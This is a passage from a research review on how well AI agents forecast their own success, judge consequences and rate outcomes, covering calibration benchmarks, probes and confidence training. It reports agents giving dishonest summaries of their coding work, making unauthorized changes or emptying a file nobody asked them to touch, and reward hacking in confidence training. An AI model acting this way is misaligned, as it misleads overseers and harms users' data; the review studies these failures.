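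Overconfidence in the individual steps can matter much more than the dependence between them. If an agent states 90% confidence in each of four independent steps that each succeed 70% of the time, it will forecast a 66% chance of completing the task when the true chance is 24%. In another test by Lin and colleagues, models answered questions in chains of four. Their calibration errors were 0.16 to 0.20 on single questions and 0.36 to 0.53 on whole chains. Only one of the four conditions showed any sign of correlated errors. The correlation there was weak (about 0.09), and compounded overconfidence contributed about ten times as much to the error as the correlation did.

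### A comparison with counting steps

Lin and colleagues also asked agents directly for the chance that the whole task would succeed. They compared the answers with a simple forecast based only on the number of steps the agent had taken so far and the results of other runs on the same kind of task. The agent has at most six steps in HotpotQA, where it looks up facts to answer a question, and up to 50 in ALFWorld.

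| Task and model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step count | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.125 | 0.046 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.209 | 0.021 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.650 | 0.009 |

On HotpotQA, neither difference was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, did rank its HotpotQA runs significantly better than the step count, but the step count was no better than chance because nearly all of the runs were short. Gemini's calibration error was 0.248, higher than the smaller Qwen model's.

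In ALFWorld, the step count predicted success better than the agents' own forecasts on every measure. Successful runs tend to finish early and failing ones continue to the limit, so the chance of success falls with each additional step. The agents' forecasts didn't reflect this. Over the last ten steps, Qwen overestimated its chance of success by 42 percentage points on average and Llama by 83. Llama's AUROC was 0.29, well below chance, which means it tended to be more confident in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded.

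The simple forecast had an advantage because Lin and colleagues fitted it to known results, while the agents received no such data. When the researchers recalibrated Llama's confidence with the same kind of data, its calibration error fell below 0.001, but its AUROC was only 0.50 because the correction had moved the forecasts close to the average success rate.

The agents were also confident when they went wrong. Among runs that contained a wrong step, average confidence in the first wrong action was 86% for Qwen and 84% for Llama. Only 10% of those Qwen runs and 8% of those Llama runs succeeded.

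### Planning a set of tasks

An agent with a limited budget has to forecast both whether it will succeed at each task and how much of the budget the task will use. Al Nazi and Dipta (2026) tested both forecasts together in *TRIAGE*, using math, science, programming and general expert questions. They first had each model attempt every problem once and recorded whether it succeeded and how many tokens (words or parts of words) it used. They then showed the model a set of about 30 problems and gave it a budget of half the tokens it had used on them. Without seeing the earlier results, the model had to choose which problems to attempt, put them in order and allocate tokens to each.

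A score of 0 means the plan did as well as a random order, and a score of 1 means it did as well as a plan made with full knowledge of the recorded results. Al Nazi and Dipta scored every plan in two ways. In the first, each problem used its recorded number of tokens, regardless of how many the model had allocated. In the second, a problem counted as solved only if the model had allocated at least as many tokens as the recorded solution used, and the whole allocation counted as used.

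Across 20 models, ten of them tested both with and without extended reasoning, the average score was 0.10 in the first version, only slightly better than random, and −0.60 in the second. The second score is harder to interpret because the random order used for comparison was not bound by any allocations. A random plan with binding allocations would probably also score below 0.

The allocations were also poor by a fairer comparison. Dividing the budget equally among the problems a model had selected closed 57% of the gap between the two versions, so the models would have done better to ignore how much of the budget each problem needed. Giving each selected problem its recorded use plus 20%, within the same total budget, closed 89%. A model can waste its budget even when it has no failures to predict. In sets made up entirely of problems the model had already solved, plans with binding allocations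 still scored below 0 in 66 of 71 sets.

Extended reasoning usually made models more accurate but didn't consistently improve their plans. It helped more with questions that had no answer. On average, ten models left 47% of these questions out of their plans with extended reasoning and 26% without it.

### When deployed agents stop to ask

In real use, an agent that is unsure can stop and ask the user. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines this in about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

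The frequency of questions therefore rises with difficulty, as it should if the agent has some idea of when it might go wrong. But the common reasons for stopping have little to do with doubts about its own ability:

| Reason Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
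| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Many of these questions are about what the user wants or about something only the user can provide, so an agent may need to ask them even if it could accurately predict whether each option would succeed. Harder tasks also involve more choices and more missing information, so an agent could ask more questions on them even if it couldn't predict its own failures.

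Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. A Claude model also classified the tasks and the reasons. Most importantly, nobody knows how the work would have turned out if the agent had continued without asking, so the data can't show whether it stopped on the tasks it would otherwise have failed.

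In the system card published with Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was actually unsure of. Opus 5 also made slightly more false factual claims than Opus 4.8, although it was more accurate overall. An agent that expresses confidence when it is unsure will give misleading forecasts even if its underlying judgment is good.

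Agents' reports on finished work may be becoming more honest. According to Digital Applied (2026), the system card for Claude Fable 5 puts the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work at 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. But an honest agent can report only the problems it noticed, and the reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' test forecast a high chance of success for faulty code because they missed the faults.

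## Can an agent judge the consequences of actions it has not taken?

To value an action, an agent has to predict its consequences and then rate how good they are. A forecast of task success covers only part of the prediction, because an action usually has effects besides completing or failing the task.

Suppose an agent considers moving a company's orders to a new supplier. It predicts that the move will save $100,000 a year and cost ten jobs at the old supplier, and it rates that result 7. In fact, the move would cost ten jobs but save only $60,000. Suppose also that a flawless judge would rate the predicted result 6 and the actual result 4. The agent's estimate is then 3 too high, and the error has two parts:

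- The rating error is 7 − 6 = 1, because the agent overrates the result it predicts.
- The prediction error is 6 − 4 = 2, because the actual result is worse than the predicted one.

If the two errors are independent, their variances add up to σ². A year later, the company can count the savings and the jobs to see how far off the prediction was. But it can't measure the rating error from its accounts, because they don't show how many dollars a job is worth.

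### Success with side effects

An agent can complete a task and still cause harm. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to write a script to append the contents of one file to another. The user didn't want the text added twice if the script ran again. The agent met this requirement by emptying the source file, which nobody had asked it to change.

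Four frontier agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95.1% of the 150 tasks in this benchmark, but only 37.0% without causing the specific harm that each task tested for. Chen and colleagues kept only tasks that a weaker agent had completed while causing that harm, so the results show that the stronger agents often made the same mistakes, but not how often agents cause harm in ordinary use.

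*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found a lower rate in office work with email, calendars and support tickets. Eleven models met the user's goal in 89.2% of 2,211 runs, and 12.8% of those successful runs also included a change the user hadn't authorized. On tasks with unambiguous instructions, the share was 4.1%. A model's completion rate was a poor guide to how often it made unauthorized changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek made unauthorized changes in 23.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

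Neither benchmark shows which step went wrong. The agent that emptied the file may not have considered that the user might need it, or may have considered this and judged the loss unimportant. The office benchmark also doesn't measure how bad the unauthorized changes were, so a needless comment on a ticket counts the same as an email to the wrong client.

### Predicting what other people will do

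Many consequences depend on other people's choices. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on such consequences using Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Each round, the players write their orders in secret, and the game carries them all out at once. The rules determine the result exactly, so a program (the rules engine) can compute what would have happened if a player had given different orders.

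Ni and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models on records of games between people, and tested GPT-6-Sol without extra training. The models had to predict the next board, either from every player's orders or from only one player's orders. A prediction counted as an exact match only if the whole board was right.

| Model | Orders it received | All rounds | Movement rounds | Other rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
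| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | All players' | 65.1% | 30.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | One player's | 20.8% | 1.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-6-Sol | All players' | 40.5% | 10.1% | 71.4% |
| GPT-6-Sol | One player's | 7.5% | 1.4% | 13.7% |

More training data helped the models learn the rules more than it helped them predict what the players would do. With 16 times as much data, Qwen3-8B's exact matches rose to 93.8% when it was given all the orders, but only to 24.4% when it was given one player's. On movement rounds, where the players' orders interact most, exact matches stayed below 2% when it was given one player's orders.

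Some of this failure is unavoidable. People don't always play the same way from the same position, so even a model that assigned every order its exact probability would often predict the wrong board. A low exact-match rate therefore doesn't prove that a model's estimate of a move's average value would be wrong.

### Plans that worked only inside the model

Ni and colleagues next tested whether plans that succeed in a model's simulated game also succeed in the real one. For ten simulated rounds, an existing Diplomacy program, DipNet, chose the agent's orders and the language model predicted each new board. The researchers then replayed those orders in the rules engine against six opponents that DipNet also controlled. The agent succeeded if it finished with at least as many supply centers (the places players compete for) as it started with.

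| Model | Other players' orders | Success inside the model | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | Unknown | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | Known | 55.8% | 50.8% |
| GPT-6-Sol | Unknown | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| GPT-6-Sol | Known | 41.0% | 41.4% |

The optimizer's curse does not explain this gap, because the agent never compared several plans and picked the one with the best prediction. DipNet's own results help explain it. When DipNet played the agent's side directly in the rules engine, it succeeded 65.0% of the time, which is 17.8 percentage points lower than its success rate inside Qwen3-1.7B.

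Those 17.8 points probably come from a bias in the model, whose simulated opponents were too easy to beat. Mistakes about the rules don't seem to explain them, since the success rate inside the model was below 65% when DipNet supplied the opponents' orders.

The remaining 23.8-point drop, from 65.0% to 41.2%, came from following a plan made for a different game. The agent's orders responded to boards that never appeared, and the engine ignored orders that had become illegal. An agent that looks at the real board before each move would avoid much of this loss.

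### The optimizer's curse in an agent's choices

In another test, the agent looked at the real board and chose among several options. In each movement round, DipNet proposed up to ten sets of orders, and the language model predicted the board after each. The agent scored each predicted board by the number of supply centers it would own, plus 0.1 for each surviving unit, and chose the set with the highest score.

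Having more candidates helped the agent when the model had access to the other players' orders. With ten candidates, a Qwen3-1.7B model trained on the larger dataset was nearly as useful as the rules engine. Without those orders, extra candidates brought almost no benefit. When Ni and colleagues then increased the number of candidates to as many as 32, the predicted gain of the chosen orders kept rising, but the real gain did not.

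This is the optimizer's curse, measured in an agent. With more candidates, the agent is more likely to find one that the model greatly overrates. Suppose no candidate would gain anything, but the model overrates each one by an amount drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.3 supply centers and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Candidates | Part due to bias | Part due to selection | Predicted gain | Real gain |
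|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.77 | 1.07 | 0 |
| 32 | 0.3 | 1.03 | 1.33 | 0 |

With a single candidate there is no selection, so the average gap between predicted and real gain measures the bias. The growth in the gap as the list gets longer comes from selection, if the extra candidates are of the same kind as the first. The candidates in Ni and colleagues' test may have differed in kind, because one was DipNet's preferred orders and the rest were random variations. If the model predicts weak play from opponents, it may overrate reckless orders more than cautious ones, and this uneven bias would add to σ².

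The model also seemed to predict different orders from the other players depending on which candidate it was evaluating. Ni and colleagues changed the agent's orders and looked at cases where the rules engine showed that this did not affect the next board. Qwen3-8B still predicted a difference in 59.6% of these cases when it was not given the other players' orders, and in 29.4% when it was.

Diplomacy players write their orders at the same time, so changing the agent's orders can't change what the others do in that round. If a model predicted the same opposing orders for every set of orders the agent was considering, some of its errors would be the same for each set and would cancel when the agent compared them. But a single prediction of the opponents' orders can still favor the wrong choice, and Ni and colleagues recommend planning for a range of possible opposing moves.

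### A market without a rules engine

Ni and colleagues' other test used Polymarket, where people bet on future events by buying and selling shares. The models predicted whether a share's price would fall, stay the same or rise over the next hour. Qwen3-1.7B was right 66.1% of the time when given every trader's orders and 59.9% when given only one trader's.

The drop is smaller partly because many of the chosen cases began with a large order by the trader in question. Knowing the other traders' orders improved accuracy by about one point when that trader placed a large order, and by about 22 points when that trader did nothing.

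No engine can show what the price would have been if a trader had acted differently. As a rough check, Ni and colleagues reversed the trader's orders and compared the change in each model's prediction with the average price response in past data. GPT-6-Luna's prediction moved in the expected direction 94% of the time, compared with 52% for the fine-tuned Qwen models, which often predicted little or no response. Yet the Qwen models predicted the prices that actually followed more accurately, at about 60% compared with 46% for GPT-6-Luna. A model can therefore forecast events well but judge the effect of an action poorly, although past averages only approximate the true effect.

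The Polymarket test also measured one kind of calibration, by comparing the average probability a model gave to the price staying the same with how often it did. Qwen3-1.7B's average closely matched the observed frequency over five minutes, an hour and a day. The GPT-6 models' averages were too high, and by more over longer periods. In a separate test of 24-hour forecasts, GPT-6-Luna predicted no change in 34% to 45% of cases, but the price was unchanged in 3.6%.

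### When only the agent acts

Prediction is easier when only the agent's own actions change its environment. Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, trained a small model on about 497,000 earlier runs of machine-learning programs to predict what a program will print when it runs, including error messages and its final score. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, used no training and instead gave language models a growing record of what had happened after similar actions in two text simulators, one of household chores and one of school science experiments.

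| What the model predicts | Correct without training or records | Correct with them |
|---|---|---|
| Output of machine-learning programs | 41.1% (best model) | 77.9% |
| Result of a household action | 1.6% to 3.6% | 37.0% to 56.4% |
| Result of a science action | 0.4% to 7.6% | 29.8% to 62.0% |

The rows aren't comparable because Ko and colleagues accepted any output with the right meaning, while Zhang and colleagues required the exact text. The figures in the simulators are very low partly because the models had no information about how the simulator phrases its replies. Even the trained model depended on familiar tasks. It was right 53.3% of the time on three tasks that Ko and colleagues left out of its training.

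Ko and colleagues' model also reports its confidence, the probability it gives to the most likely type of outcome, such as a clean run or a particular error. When they sorted the predictions into five groups by confidence, accuracy rose with confidence. Their agent used this confidence to decide when to actually run a program, which reduced running time by 30% to 40% with broadly similar results. The agent also ran any program whose predicted score was the best so far, however confident the model was. Those predictions are the ones the optimizer's curse is most likely to inflate.

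*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes two related ways to use real runs. The first runs a few of the top-rated proposals and adds their outcomes to the records the model reads before its next predictions. The second fits a curve that converts predicted results into realistic ones without changing their order, so it corrects inflated predictions but not a wrong ranking.

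Better predictions don't always lead to better actions. Zhang and colleagues cleared the agents' records before each new task but let them keep records between their five attempts at a task. Exact matches in the science simulator fell from 51.6% to 20.7%, but the task completion rate fell by only about one percentage point. Many wrong predictions don't affect the agent's choice, and it can often correct a mistake once it sees the real result. Hiding low-confidence predictions from the agent raised success in all eight combinations of model, agent design and simulator, but in two of them the agent still did worse than it had with no predictions.

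Carefully testing the agent's beliefs about its surroundings produced larger gains. In *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an agent turned surprising results into rules about what its actions do. A rule could influence the agent only after evidence from separate occasions had supported it, not counting the event that first suggested the rule. In the household simulator, the method raised the success rate from 42.5% to 66.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 44.8% to 76.1% with GPT-5.4.

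An agent can't learn by trial and error whether deleting a company's only backup is safe. Simulated environments are a partial substitute, because the agent can gather evidence in them and its mistakes do little harm. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trains a language model to imitate seven kinds of software environment, including command lines and websites, and proposes using the model where real actions would be irreversible. But the agent would then depend on the simulator's predictions in the cases where they are hardest to check.

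### Can models foresee harm?

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict that an action will break a safety rule. It asked seven models about the next action and later ones in recorded runs of office and household tasks. Several models predicted a much smaller share of the violations after the first action, though their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable.

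A model can have high accuracy and still miss most harmful actions, because most actions are safe. Suppose 10 of 100 actions are harmful and a model raises no false alarms. If it catches eight of the harmful actions, its accuracy is 98%. If it catches only three, its accuracy is still 93%. Average error can hide the same problem in an agent's value estimates, since rare and serious harms have little effect on the average unless the errors on them are large.

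Zhao and colleagues also let predictions block an agent's actions during office tasks. With Qwen3.5-27B, this raised the safety score from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. But the score rose further, to 88.6, when they replaced the explanations with irrelevant text, and to 90.1 when they reversed the predictions. With reversed predictions, the agent completed much less of its work, with a completion score of 13.7 compared with 82.4 for the real predictions. An agent that does very little will break few rules, so a higher safety score doesn't show that the agent foresaw the harm.

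### How stable are a model's ratings?

An agent that predicts a result perfectly still has to rate it, and language models' ratings can change for reasons unrelated to the result. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that models often gave the same text different scores in separate runs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) asked models which of two answers was better, then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and an early version of Claude did so in 24%. Those models are now old, and the answers were hard to tell apart.

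Moral judgments can also depend on wording. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave language models and people realistic moral dilemmas. Most of the models tended to answer "no" regardless of how the question was worded, so rewording it could reverse their advice. If a nurse asks "Should I report my colleague?" and then "Should I keep quiet?", a model with this tendency may answer "no" to both. People didn't show this bias. The models also had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing over acting. A comparison of models with and without fine-tuning suggested that both tendencies came from training the models as chatbots.

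An agent can measure the effect of wording by asking a question in two forms, one where "yes" means acting and one where "no" means acting. Suppose a model recommends acting 30% of the time in the first form and 60% in the second. If its tendency to say "no" is equally strong in both, that tendency lowers the first figure by 15 points and raises the second by 15, so averaging them to 45% removes its effect. Averaging does not remove any excessive preference for doing nothing, because that preference lowers both figures.

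### Why consistency is not enough

Inconsistent ratings put a minimum on the error. If an agent rates the same result 8 when it is worded one way and 4 when it is worded another, the average squared error of the two ratings is at least 4, whatever the true value is. The agent can use their average, 6, but the disagreement doesn't show how far 6 is from the true value.

An agent's ratings can be consistent and still share an error of any size, because repeating or rewording a question reveals only the errors that vary between answers. The Diplomacy experiment illustrates this for predictions, which can be checked against the game's rules engine. The fine-tuned Qwen models gave the same answer every time within each of 17 groups of repeated questions. Yet even when they knew all the orders, they predicted a difference in about 30% of the cases where changing the agent's orders made none.

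Agreement between models has the same weakness. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) asked 28 models about 1,367 moral choices. In clear cases, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, most models chose the common-sense action. In ambiguous cases, many were uncertain, but some had clear preferences, and models from commercial developers tended to agree with one another. The commercial models may have agreed because they had found the better answer, or because they had learned the same attitudes from similar training.

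To tell these apart, an agent would need a way to check the rating itself, and every possible check is open to dispute. It could ask the people affected whether they are glad about the result, but satisfaction may not be all that matters, and some of them may be unable to answer. It could also ask experts or take a vote, but majorities have endorsed slavery.

It is debatable whether even the models' preference for doing nothing is an error. Someone who judges actions only by their results would call it a bias, but someone who believes that causing harm is worse than allowing it might say that the models are right and most people are too willing to act. Data on what happens after each choice wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the two sides could agree on all the consequences.

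### Can an agent find the flaws in its own values?

In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic argues that because training is imperfect, a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without being aware of it. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development. An agent with flawed values would use them to rate a result, check the rating and decide how much to trust the check, so the flaw would affect all three steps. Human overseers make mistakes too, but they may notice a flaw that the agent's checks miss.

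Many philosophers would reply that careful reasoning can find mistakes in a person's values without any outside measurement. John Rawls describes one method, reflective equilibrium, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971): people compare their judgments about particular cases with their general principles and revise either until they fit together. Peter Singer argues in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that people who try to justify their actions to others find it hard to defend counting only their own group's interests, so reasoning can lead them to care about outsiders. An agent might likewise notice that it gives less weight to a harm when strangers suffer it, find no good reason for the difference, and correct its ratings.

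The constitution asks Claude to approach moral questions with the rigor and humility it would bring to open factual questions, and to adjust its principles and intuitions in light of each other. People disagree about how far an agent should trust the result. Richard Brandt objected in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that making moral beliefs coherent does not make them credible if they had no credibility to begin with. Suppose one agent gives no weight to animal suffering and another gives it as much weight as human suffering. Each could apply its view consistently to every case and find nothing to correct.

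Whether reasoning would expose a flaw in an agent's values depends on how the flaw relates to the agent's other values. If an agent generally cares about suffering but ignores it in one kind of case, its general concern conflicts with the exception and can lead it to correct the flaw. If the flaw also shapes which principles the agent finds plausible and which objections it takes seriously, reasoning may make the flawed view more coherent and the agent more confident in it.

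## Can training or internal signals make self-assessment more accurate?

A language model's stated confidence may leave out information the model computed while it worked. Developers can try to read that information from inside the model, or train the model to state better probabilities. Both methods learn from known outcomes, so the evidence comes from questions and tasks that a program can check and doesn't cover a model's ratings of how good a result is.

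### Probes

As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these activations to predict whether the model is right. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights that work best on questions with known answers, then test the probe on new ones.

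Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes on three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 50 times, and the researchers treated the share of correct answers as its true chance of success. The probe predicted this share before the model began to answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, it explained up to 55% of the variation on test questions. The other 45%, apart from any constant bias, is the error variance of the probe's forecasts, which the researchers could measure because the model had answered each question many times.

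A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when it rated itself without solving the problem. Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For these two probes, it was below 0.04 in every layer.

This is weaker evidence of separation than it may seem, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, and two perpendicular probes can still make similar predictions if the activations they use are correlated. Miao and Ungar therefore compared sets of ten directions for accuracy and for stated confidence, and found them almost as far apart as random sets.

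They then used steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the activations. Their pattern was the average difference between a model's activations when it stated high confidence and when it stated low confidence about the same question. Adding the pattern raised stated confidence, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. For each question, they chose how much to add or subtract so that the stated confidence would match the probe's prediction. On math problems, this reduced the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

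Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to express it. The results also fit a weaker interpretation, that the activations contain clues to a question's difficulty and the probe learned from marked answers what those clues mean. Steering adds no further information, so a developer who has the probe could use its prediction directly.

### The parts of a model that inflate confidence

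Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the components that raise a model's stated confidence. They took questions that two models with 3 billion parameters had answered wrongly but confidently, replaced each wrong answer in the conversation with the correct one, and studied the cases where this made the model less confident. By comparing the activations in the two versions, they traced the inflated confidence to a small group of components, mostly in the middle and late layers. Removing 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high over low confidence figures.

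Adjusting the ten most important components reduced the ECE on a set of factual questions from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.018 for Llama. The Llama setting with the lowest ECE had a Brier score of 0.161, but a gentler adjustment had a better Brier score of 0.146 despite a higher ECE of 0.063. The answers were the same in both cases, so the setting with the lower ECE must have been worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

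### Probes that predict an agent's success

In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) applied probes to agents that worked for up to ten turns on Bash, SQL or Python tasks. Their main probe averages the activations from the end of each action to predict whether the task succeeded. They compared this probe with the probabilities the model gave to its own words, and with a classifier that uses the pattern of those probabilities over the whole run. The last three columns show AUROC.

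| Model and task | Success rate | Word probabilities | Pattern over the run | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, Bash | 33.5% | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 14B, SQL | 71.3% | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 14B, Python | 51.0% | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 7B, Bash | 30.3% | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 7B, SQL | 67.4% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 7B, Python | 47.3% | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Bash | 22.5% | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
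| DeepSeek 6.7B, SQL | 50.0% | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Python | 35.6% | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

The probe had the highest AUROC in eight of the nine rows. In the other row, the best method was a second internal one, which measures how much the activations change from one step to the next. Its AUROC was 0.73.

These signals are useful but leave much uncertainty. The probe lowered the Brier score by between 4% and 31% compared with always stating the average success rate. It uses activations from the whole run, so it assesses finished work and can't help an agent choose its first action. Because each agent tried each task only once, the results don't show whether the probe recognizes good attempts or just easy tasks.

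### Why the Brier reward favors true probabilities

Developers can also change what a model says about itself by rewarding it for accurate confidence. Let c be the probability of success that the model states, and let Y be 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The Brier reward is 1 − (c − Y)². If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is

p[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p)(1 − c²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

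Changing c affects only the last term, which is zero when c = p and lowers the reward otherwise. If p is 70%, the model's average reward is 0.79 for stating 70%, 0.75 for stating 90% and 0.70 for stating 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if stating the true probability always gives a higher average reward than stating anything else. The reward 1 − |c − Y| is not proper, because at the same p it averages 0.58 for stating 70% and 0.70 for stating 100%.

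The reward lost to inaccuracy, (c − p)², is the squared error of the forecast. Its average over many tasks is σ² plus the square of any constant bias, so this training can reduce the error variance without anyone measuring it, but it can't show how much error remains. A model that can't tell hard tasks from easy ones gets the most reward by stating the average chance of success for every task, which leaves the hidden error variance described earlier.

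### Training for correct answers and accurate confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) combined this idea with ordinary training for correct answers. Its method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracts (c − Y)² whether or not the answer is correct.

When c = p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so the model earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would be a perfectly accurate self-assessment, but it would earn 0. The logarithmic score is also proper, but using it can favor deliberately wrong answers. If the best available answer has a 50% chance of being right, giving it and stating 50% earns an average of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0.

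Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and they removed some of those paragraphs. The table compares RLCR with ways to get a confidence figure from a model trained only for correct answers.

| Source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, after training for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
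| Linear probe on that model | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Separate classifier of the same size | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Stated, after RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The scores in the first row match what a model would get by claiming 100% confidence in every answer. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. On math problems, it reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.26 to 0.10. Most of the improvement in the Brier score came from removing overconfidence, since a model that always stated 62% confidence would have scored 0.235. Ranking answers by the probabilities of their words still worked slightly better than ranking them by RLCR's stated confidence.

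### Failed attempts to train confidence

RLCR can also improve calibration without improving discrimination. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies. When they trained one of these models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of math problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

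This happens because reinforcement learning adjusts a model using only the replies it produces. Let πᵢ be the probability that the model states confidence value i, uᵢ the average reward for that value, and J the model's average reward overall. The training pressure toward value i is πᵢ(uᵢ − J), which is small for any value the model rarely states. Suppose the true chance is 50% and the model states either 95% or 50%. The pressure toward 50% is 0.002 if the model states 95% in 99 of 100 replies, and 0.051, about 25 times as strong, if it states the two equally often.

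Wang and colleagues addressed this by adding a fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning, with examples spread evenly over the range of confidence values. Each example's target confidence was the average of the model's success rate on the question and a score for the example's answer (1 if correct, 0 if not). This improved calibration and discrimination with all five training methods they tested.

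A lack of low-confidence examples also spoiled an experiment in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026). Cacioli tried to train a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to state in one reply a confidence level that would otherwise take ten samples to estimate. The model answered each trivia question ten times, and the number of correct answers set the confidence it should learn to state, from 5% to 95%. Following a preregistered plan, Cacioli trained only on questions where the model's most common answer was right, so nearly all the targets were high. The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%.

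In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli trained on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control with randomly shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. But the model's stated confidence was now almost always either 5% or 95%. Answers rated 5% were correct 22.3% of the time, and those rated 95% were correct 77.1% of the time. Average confidence matched average accuracy, even though confidence was off by more than 17 percentage points in both groups. Accuracy was 49.7%, about as low as in the first attempt, so training on wrong answers probably didn't cause the drop.

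Cacioli also tested six probes on the original model, and their AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.84 depending on the layer and the position in the text. A weak result from one probe, such as the 0.55 for RLCR in the table, therefore doesn't show that the activations contain little information.

Rewarding a model for expressing uncertainty can also cause problems. *UCPO* examines overconfidence and reward hacking (earning a high reward without the intended behavior) in current training methods. To address them, it scores certain and uncertain replies separately and adjusts the reward for uncertainty as training proceeds.

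### Training an agent to forecast a whole task

An agent on a long task has to forecast an outcome that may be dozens of steps away. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B to make such forecasts in ALFWorld, the simulated household. The agent attempted each task six times and stated at every step how likely the attempt was to succeed. A reward based on the Brier score then compared each forecast with the attempt's final outcome. This required no extra runs because the training algorithm already compares several attempts at the same task.

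Four versions of the reward reduced the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the agent's success rate stayed near 20%. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Failed attempts last longer, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always stated 5.7% would have had an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054, while the trained agents had Brier scores of 0.044 to 0.054.

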